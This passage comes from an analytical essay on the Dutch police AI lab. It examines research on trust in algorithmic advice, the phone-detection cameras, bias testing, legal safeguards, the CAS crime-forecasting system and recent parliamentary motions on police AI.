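Openness can be worthwhile even if it leaves trust unchanged. In her doctoral thesis, Nieuwenhuizen found that organisations often improve their algorithmic processes when they have to show them to outsiders (Utrecht University's *Algorithmic transparency in government* calls this the "disciplinary function" of transparency). She also concluded that the same information can't serve citizens, regulators and journalists equally well. Public algorithm registers are one example. *Algorithm Registers* (Nieuwenhuizen, 2025) reports some scholars'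 objection that governments list only politically harmless algorithms and publish little that helps to hold them to account.

### Officers and escape routes

Explanations had much less effect on police officers. Bex's example is the system for predicting escape routes. He says dispatchers followed its predictions only when these matched their own intuitions, and that explanations hardly influenced them.

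The experiment he cites was somewhat different. In *Just like I thought*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen surveyed 124 street-level officers online in 2021. The officers read up to three scenarios (a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing) and chose between two places to intercept the suspects. A mock system recommended one of the places, with or without an explanation.

The researchers had interviewed officers beforehand to find out which place they would favour. For the cash machine robbery, officers favoured the place near the highway, because these robbers usually escape in fast cars. Across 294 completed scenarios, the officers' average trust in the recommendation, on a scale from 1 to 7, was as follows.

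| Recommendation | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicted with officers' judgement | 4.73 | 4.98 |
| Matched officers' judgement | 5.26 | 5.25 |

Matching advice scored about 0.4 points higher, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.003). Explanations had no statistically significant effect (p = 0.33), although Selten and colleagues accept that a larger sample might reveal a small one.

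These results are less dramatic than Bex's summary. Officers trusted conflicting advice less, but still rated it above the midpoint of the scale. None of the study's three hypotheses directly compares how often officers followed matching and conflicting advice. They link following advice to trusting it. Each extra point of trust raised the odds of following the advice by a little over a quarter, and this result was only just significant.

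The explanations were also weak. The researchers wrote them as short texts, and the one for the highway told officers that robbers often flee that way, which they already knew. Figures on where earlier suspects had gone might have been more persuasive. The experiment is good evidence that a sentence of explanation doesn't help much, but it is limited evidence about better explanations.

Bex concludes that if such a system is more accurate or faster than people, the police should train dispatchers to follow it. That is reasonable, but the experiment can't establish whether the condition holds. No real suspects fled, so the scenarios had no correct answer, and we can't tell whether an officer who overruled the system was right or stubborn. For the same reason, the experiment gives little support to Selten and colleagues' more reassuring conclusion that officers can correct faulty recommendations.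 It shows that officers favour their own judgement, which would correct some errors and preserve others.

### When the advice is wrong

To find out whether explanations improve decisions, researchers need cases with known answers and a system that is sometimes wrong. A good explanation should make people follow correct advice more often and incorrect advice less often.

*Better not faster?*, by Koen Verdenius, Grimmelikhuijsen, Bex and Nagtegaal, probably comes closest among the lab's studies to testing whether explanations help. It was still under review in March 2026. Verdenius is a PhD candidate who studies how legal and police professionals use AI and how their biases affect their decisions, according to Utrecht University's *Koen Verdenius MSc*. Bex reports that AI support made people better at recognising fraudulent web shops, and that users still wanted to stay in control and form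 their own judgement. To measure this improvement, the researchers must have known which shops were fraudulent. Bex doesn't separate the effect of the explanations from that of the advice, or say how people did when the AI was wrong.

Evidence from a related police task is discouraging. *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) compared how text, visual and combined explanations of predictive policing advice affected retired police officers and lay people. None of the explanations helped participants trust the system to an appropriate degree. The combined form increased the officers' trust without improving their decisions, which shows the danger of using trust as the measure of success.

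*In Search of Verifiability* (2023), a review of experiments on AI advice, offers a plausible reason. Most explanations describe how the AI reached its recommendation, but people need a way to check whether the recommendation is correct. People and AI together did better than either alone only when the explanation allowed such a check. In experiments on spotting fake reviews, for example, highlighting parts of the text did not help.

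Highlighting may work better for the lab's "paid" classifier than for detecting fake reviews. Anyone who reads "I paid him in good faith" can see that the sender claims to have paid, whereas no phrase in a review can prove that the review is fake.

A complainant can check only one of the two reasons in Nieuwenhuizen's rewritten messages. She can count the days since the promised delivery to see whether she has waited long enough, but she can't check why the police consider a web shop trustworthy. If an analyst has cleared a fraudulent shop by mistake, the explanation may persuade its victims not to report it.

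## What the lab means by responsible AI, and how the claim holds up

Responsible AI has to mean more than explainable AI, because a clear explanation can still lead a fraud victim not to report the crime. The lab says it aims to make the Netherlands safer "in a socially, legally and ethically responsible manner", but on the lab's page Utrecht University doesn't define those words or explain how to test whether the lab's work meets them.

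In Utrecht University's *Floris Bex appointed Professor of Innovation in AI & Law*, Bex argues that organisations central to the rule of law, such as the police and the judiciary, should take responsibility for AI themselves. They could then work with universities to help develop and regulate it on the basis of European values and fundamental rights. In his 2026 lecture, he adds that you don't have to be Google or OpenAI to build responsible AI that matters, or wait for the European Commission before setting limits.

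He contrasts this with the "algorithmic drama", a term he takes from Malte Ziewitz. Optimists believe that better AI will take care of the risks, while pessimists stress the dangers and want more regulation, perhaps even bans. Bex would rather tell "short stories" about everyday use, such as a citizen filing a report or a judge giving reasons for a verdict. He also wants lawyers, public administration scholars and media scholars to study these cases alongside computer scientists.

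This is a sensible way to do research, but researchers can only study the everyday use of a system after someone has decided to adopt it. The approach therefore misses some of the pessimists' objections, which are about that decision.

### Control over the design

The police use a camera system to detect drivers holding a phone. Image recognition software picks out pictures in which the driver seems to be holding one. An officer checks each picture, because the phone may be in a dashboard holder.

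Fest and colleagues evaluated the system in 2024. According to Bex, they found it a best practice in "value-sensitive design", in which developers build values such as privacy into a system from the start. The system doesn't store pictures that the software hasn't flagged, and it shows only the driver's side of the car. The developers trained the software on representative data and built both software and hardware in-house, which keeps control with the police. Bex contrasts this with COMPAS, an American system for predicting reoffending that outsiders could not inspect because a company owned it. (He doesn't say that the lab built the cameras, so they are better evidence for his views on police ownership than for the lab's own work.)

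The evaluation also found that when officers weren't sure whether a driver was holding a phone, they photographed the screen with their own phones and sent the picture to a colleague. This created extra copies of pictures that the designers had tried to keep to a minimum. Bex recommends training the users, but a button for consulting a colleague inside the system would probably work better, since officers will still have a good reason to want a second opinion after the training.

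The other problem was that many new cars have a sun-blocking film on the windscreen, which makes it hard for the software to detect a phone, so it catches drivers of older cars more easily. The officer's check protects innocent drivers, but it can't correct this imbalance, because officers never see the pictures the software failed to flag.

Privacy and fairness conflict here. To find out how many offenders the software misses behind the film, somebody would have to look at unflagged pictures, which the system doesn't store. The police could keep a small random sample for testing and delete it soon afterwards, but that would somewhat reduce the privacy of drivers who did nothing wrong. Calling the design "responsible" doesn't settle whether the testing would justify that loss of privacy.

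In-house development also improves openness less than the comparison with COMPAS suggests. Justice minister Grapperhaus told the Tweede Kamer in 2020 that the police sometimes have to keep their methods of data analysis secret, because people who know the methods can change their behaviour to avoid detection. A force that builds its own software no longer depends on a company's trade secrets, but it can still withhold its methods, so a suspect may not find it much easier to learn how the software works.

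It is also unclear how far the in-house approach can go. The intake tool consists mostly of hand-written rules and text patterns, which a small team can build and maintain. But a police force that wants a capable language model will probably have to get it from somebody else.

### Human judgement

In his 2019 letter to the Tweede Kamer, Grapperhaus promised a "human in the loop" whenever the police use AI to make a decision. Members of parliament cited research suggesting that people under a heavy workload are more likely to accept a computer's output uncritically, and asked whether he would reduce the workload for that reason. He agreed that officers must be able to set the output aside and must not feel forced to accept it because they are busy, but he announced no measures to reduce the workload. He added that the lab was studying how AI affects staff and the organisation.

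Carlos Soares has since provided some of that evidence. In 2024 he, Grimmelikhuijsen and Meijer published an ethnography (a study based on close observation) of police staff who work with algorithms. According to Bex, Soares found that staff want to stay in control and keep forming their own judgement, even when the intake tool helps them. Bex saw the same pattern in the courts, where he helped develop a system that supports legal staff in traffic-fine cases. The staff used its recommendations but made the decisions themselves.

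These findings are reassuring for anyone who fears that staff will simply do what the computer recommends. They don't show that the staff's judgement is good, and the escape-route experiment couldn't show that either.

When a citizen follows the intake tool's advice not to file a report, no officer has to look at the case. Grapperhaus told parliament that the police do not use automated decision-making, and he has a point, since the advice isn't binding. But if no report is filed, only the complainant can catch a mistake in the advice. The police could have case workers review a random sample of the conversations that ended without a report, which would show how often the tool turns away people with a good case.

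### Fair data

Grapperhaus said the police develop AI according to "ethics by design", which includes looking for bias in the training data and compensating for it. But the police can only compensate for bias they have found, and finding it requires data they often don't have.

To measure how often a classifier is wrong, you need labelled data, which are examples with known right answers. The examples must also be representative, meaning that they resemble the cases the classifier will be used on. Suppose analysts label 1,000 messages from fraud cases, and a classifier gets 950 of them right. That result is little help in predicting its accuracy in a drugs case where everyone writes in slang. Testing for fairness is harder still. If only 20 of the 1,000 messages come from people who learned Dutch as adults, one more mistake lowers the accuracy for that group by five percentage points.

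Data protection rules add to the difficulty. Grapperhaus said that developers have to use dummy or synthetic data in a development environment, although advanced systems work better when trained on operational data. A system can therefore do well in development but have to process quite different texts once officers start using it.

Evelien van der Laan, a police data researcher who became a PhD candidate at the lab, is working on this problem. Bex describes her research as testing whether AI still works on real police data, which is often messy and incomplete. In 2026 she and three colleagues published *Evaluating Model Performance and Fairness without Labeled Representative Data* at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing.

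The lab deserves credit for studying how to estimate errors without the right answers. But any method for doing this has to assume something about how the available data differ from the real cases, and without the right answers that assumption is hard to check too. Grapperhaus assured parliament in 2020 that the police continuously checked their data, models and results for bias. If researchers were still working out how to do this in 2026, it was probably harder than he made it sound.

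### Legal limits

Grapperhaus said that, legally, AI is a technical aid for tasks the police already have the power to carry out. He gave the example of software that searches a seized phone for pictures of a certain object. He said the result has the same consequences for citizens as a search by hand.

According to Bex, Tess Veldhoven's research at the lab is about how the law of criminal procedure has to change to better regulate the use of AI in investigations. In 2025 Veldhoven, Liefrink and Robroek published a chapter on "algorithmic criminal procedure" in the Netherlands.

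The seized phone shows why the law might have to change. A detective with one afternoon to search a phone holding 30,000 photos will leave most of them unopened, which gives the owner some privacy in practice. Software can go through all of them. A rule that only settles whether the police may search the phone does not account for this difference.

According to Bex, AI4Intelligence, the project on turning seized data into usable evidence, also includes researchers from law and public management. The combination is sensible because lawyers who join during development can influence what the software records for a later trial.

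Bex says in his lecture that if the police suspect him, he has the right to know why, and that this becomes more important when AI plays a part. The protection that Grapperhaus described to parliament is strongest for people who end up in court, since a judge must be able to examine any AI the police used in the investigation. Others can ask to see the data the police hold on them, but the police can refuse if this would harm an investigation or public security. People the software flagged but the police then dropped may never learn that they were flagged.

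### Do the safeguards work?

Within the police, line managers, the force's controller and its internal audit department monitor the use of AI. Outside the force, the Inspectorate of Justice and Security supervises how the police do their work, and the Dutch Data Protection Authority supervises their use of personal data. Grapperhaus also told the Tweede Kamer that the police assess the legal, ethical and social aspects of every new development at the lab, both beforehand and during development and experiments.

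His other answers were less reassuring. The controller and the auditors were still building their knowledge of AI. The Inspectorate had about 100 full-time positions for its whole field and had not yet investigated AI. The quality framework for big data, which the lab's assessments were supposed to use, was still going through internal approval. This was the situation in February 2020, and it may well have improved since.

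Grapperhaus had also written that the police should be their own "strictest critic". Members of parliament objected, citing a murder case in Arnhem in which, they said, nine innocent people had gone to prison. They argued that a culture of fear inside the police made self-criticism impossible. Grapperhaus replied that he meant internal supervision had to be strict, not that the police made no mistakes.

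At the lab, the public administration scholar Tynke Schepers studies whether the new laws and checks on AI work or are, as Bex puts it, mainly paper safeguards. Bex treats the question as open in his lecture. Schepers's paper with Bex and two colleagues, *More than a ritual*, was still under review in March 2026.

In his earlier address, Bex announced research on the "AI audit explosion" as part of AlgoSoc, a larger Dutch project. He wanted to know whether audits lead to better AI or to a better weighing of fundamental rights. The only effect he could already see was that the police now had people whose role was to audit and examine AI, as well as people who build and use it. This organisational change could happen without any improvement in the systems.

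Bex also suggests that developers can use Explabox, the lab's testing toolkit, to answer questions in the Dutch government's impact assessment on fundamental rights, such as whether the data is biased. This is better than answering from memory, but it only helps if someone does the assessment, and the impact assessment field in the intake tool's Algorithm Register entry is empty.

A good way to check whether the assessments work as a safeguard would be to count the projects that the police changed or stopped because of them. If there are none after several years, either no project needed changing or the assessments have little effect.

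### Police employees who study the police

A PhD candidate who finds that a popular police system doesn't work usually has to tell her own employer, which can also hold back some publications. This probably sometimes influences what people choose to study.

The lab's defence is that its researchers publish in academic journals, that universities supervise the doctorates, and that scholars from other disciplines take part. Bex is also open about awkward findings, such as the photographed screens and the dispatchers' resistance to the escape-route system.

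The lab also compares well with the rest of its field. Surveys by Conrad and Zeleznikow in 2013 and 2015 found that only about 10% of AI and law papers presenting an application tested how people performed with it or whether they could use it. Bex found that only one of five papers on innovative applications at the field's 2023 conference evaluated the system with actual users.

This answers part of the objection, but the awkward findings all concern how to make a system work better, and none led Bex to suggest that the police should drop one. Outsiders can't check the police's internal evaluation of the intake tool. Bex helped to develop the tool and co-authored the trust experiments and Schepers's paper on safeguards. That is normal for a supervisor, but it means that fewer of the evaluators are outsiders than the variety of disciplines suggests. The police could do a lot to address this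 by publishing the full evaluation and letting researchers without ties to the force repeat it.

### The disputed systems are elsewhere

Another objection is that the lab's best-known tool is fairly harmless, since its advice about a missing parcel doesn't send anyone to prison. Critics worry most about systems meant to predict crime, and Amnesty International criticised predictive policing in the Netherlands in a 2020 report. Bex cites that report as one of the reasons for concern about AI and law.

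The police's crime-forecasting system, CAS (Criminaliteits Anticipatie Systeem), uses past data to estimate where certain offences are more likely, so that the police can send patrols there. In 2020 these offences included burglary, street robbery, bicycle theft, drug dealing and nuisance by young people. Regional units could add their own categories, and an analyst reviewed the results.

Grapperhaus insisted that CAS "contains no AI", in line with his narrow definition of the term. He described it as a more advanced version of the hotspot maps the police had used for years. He also stressed that it makes forecasts about areas, not people.

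The label matters less than Grapperhaus implied. Members of parliament worried that algorithms reproduce the prejudices people put into them. If the police record more drug offences in one neighbourhood because they patrol it more, a forecast based on those records will send them back there. This can happen with a simple formula or a neural network. Grapperhaus accepted that even decision trees can be biased, although he thought the bias was easier to spot in them. He did not treat CAS as risk-free. The quality framework was meant to cover algorithms in general, and the government was considering legal safeguards for area-based forecasts and for profiling.

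The police also made predictions about individuals. Grapperhaus told parliament that they used "classic" risk assessment models to estimate whether people with a police record would use violence or reoffend. He didn't name the models. The police have since discontinued one violence-risk tool, the RTI-G.

There is no evidence that the lab built CAS or the RTI-G, so it would be unfair to blame it for them. But by the same reasoning, the police can't use a carefully built fraud tool as evidence that they use algorithms responsibly in general. Grapperhaus came close to making that argument when he presented the intake tool as his example of police AI and left CAS out of the definition.

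The objection overstates how harmless the lab's work is. A text classifier that picks out one message among millions can help convict someone, and the web shop classifier can contribute to a decision to take a business offline. Still, the lab's methods would be especially valuable for the disputed systems. Developers could, for example, change only the neighbourhood in a person's file and see whether the predicted risk of violence rises.

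### From ethical standards to time savings

In one of 82 questions in 2020, members of parliament asked which ethical standards the lab had produced and which of them the police really applied. Grapperhaus named none. He referred to a 2019 white paper, *AI & Ethics at the Police* by Dechesne, Dignum and colleagues, which he summarised as saying that abstract principles need to be turned into concrete technical, individual and social requirements. He said the police were still analysing these insights and would include them in their plans where necessary. Elsewhere in the same answers, he said the police had commissioned the white paper as research.

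This was a weak answer, though the lab had been open for only a year. The work of Van der Laan, Veldhoven and Schepers is a better one, because each has turned a general principle into a question that research can answer. Their work still doesn't set standards that the police have to meet.

Members had also asked for an overview, in confidence if necessary, of all the AI applications the police were using or developing. Grapperhaus gave them a few examples and some broad categories, such as image recognition and turning speech into text.

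On 10 November 2026, two members of parliament asked for much the same overview, but with a different emphasis. *Motie van de leden Mathlouti en Struijs over inzicht in de AI-toepassingen* (Mathlouti and Struijs, 2026) asks the government to set out which AI applications the police already use, how much time and capacity these save, how they improve investigations, and how the police could "responsibly" extend the successful ones to the whole force. *Motie van het lid Coenradie over onderzoeken of AI-toepassingen de administratieve lasten* (Coenradie, 2026), submitted the same day, asks the government to investigate whether applications such as Pravos could reduce officers' paperwork. The published texts of the motions don't include the result of a vote.

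Many of the questions in 2020 were about bias, mistakes and supervision. Neither 2026 motion covers how often the systems are wrong or what happens to the people affected. If the government reports only what Mathlouti and Struijs request in their motion, the intake tool will look very good, because an internal evaluation found that it saved a lot of time per complaint. Parliament will still not learn how many fraud victims followed mistaken advice not to report.
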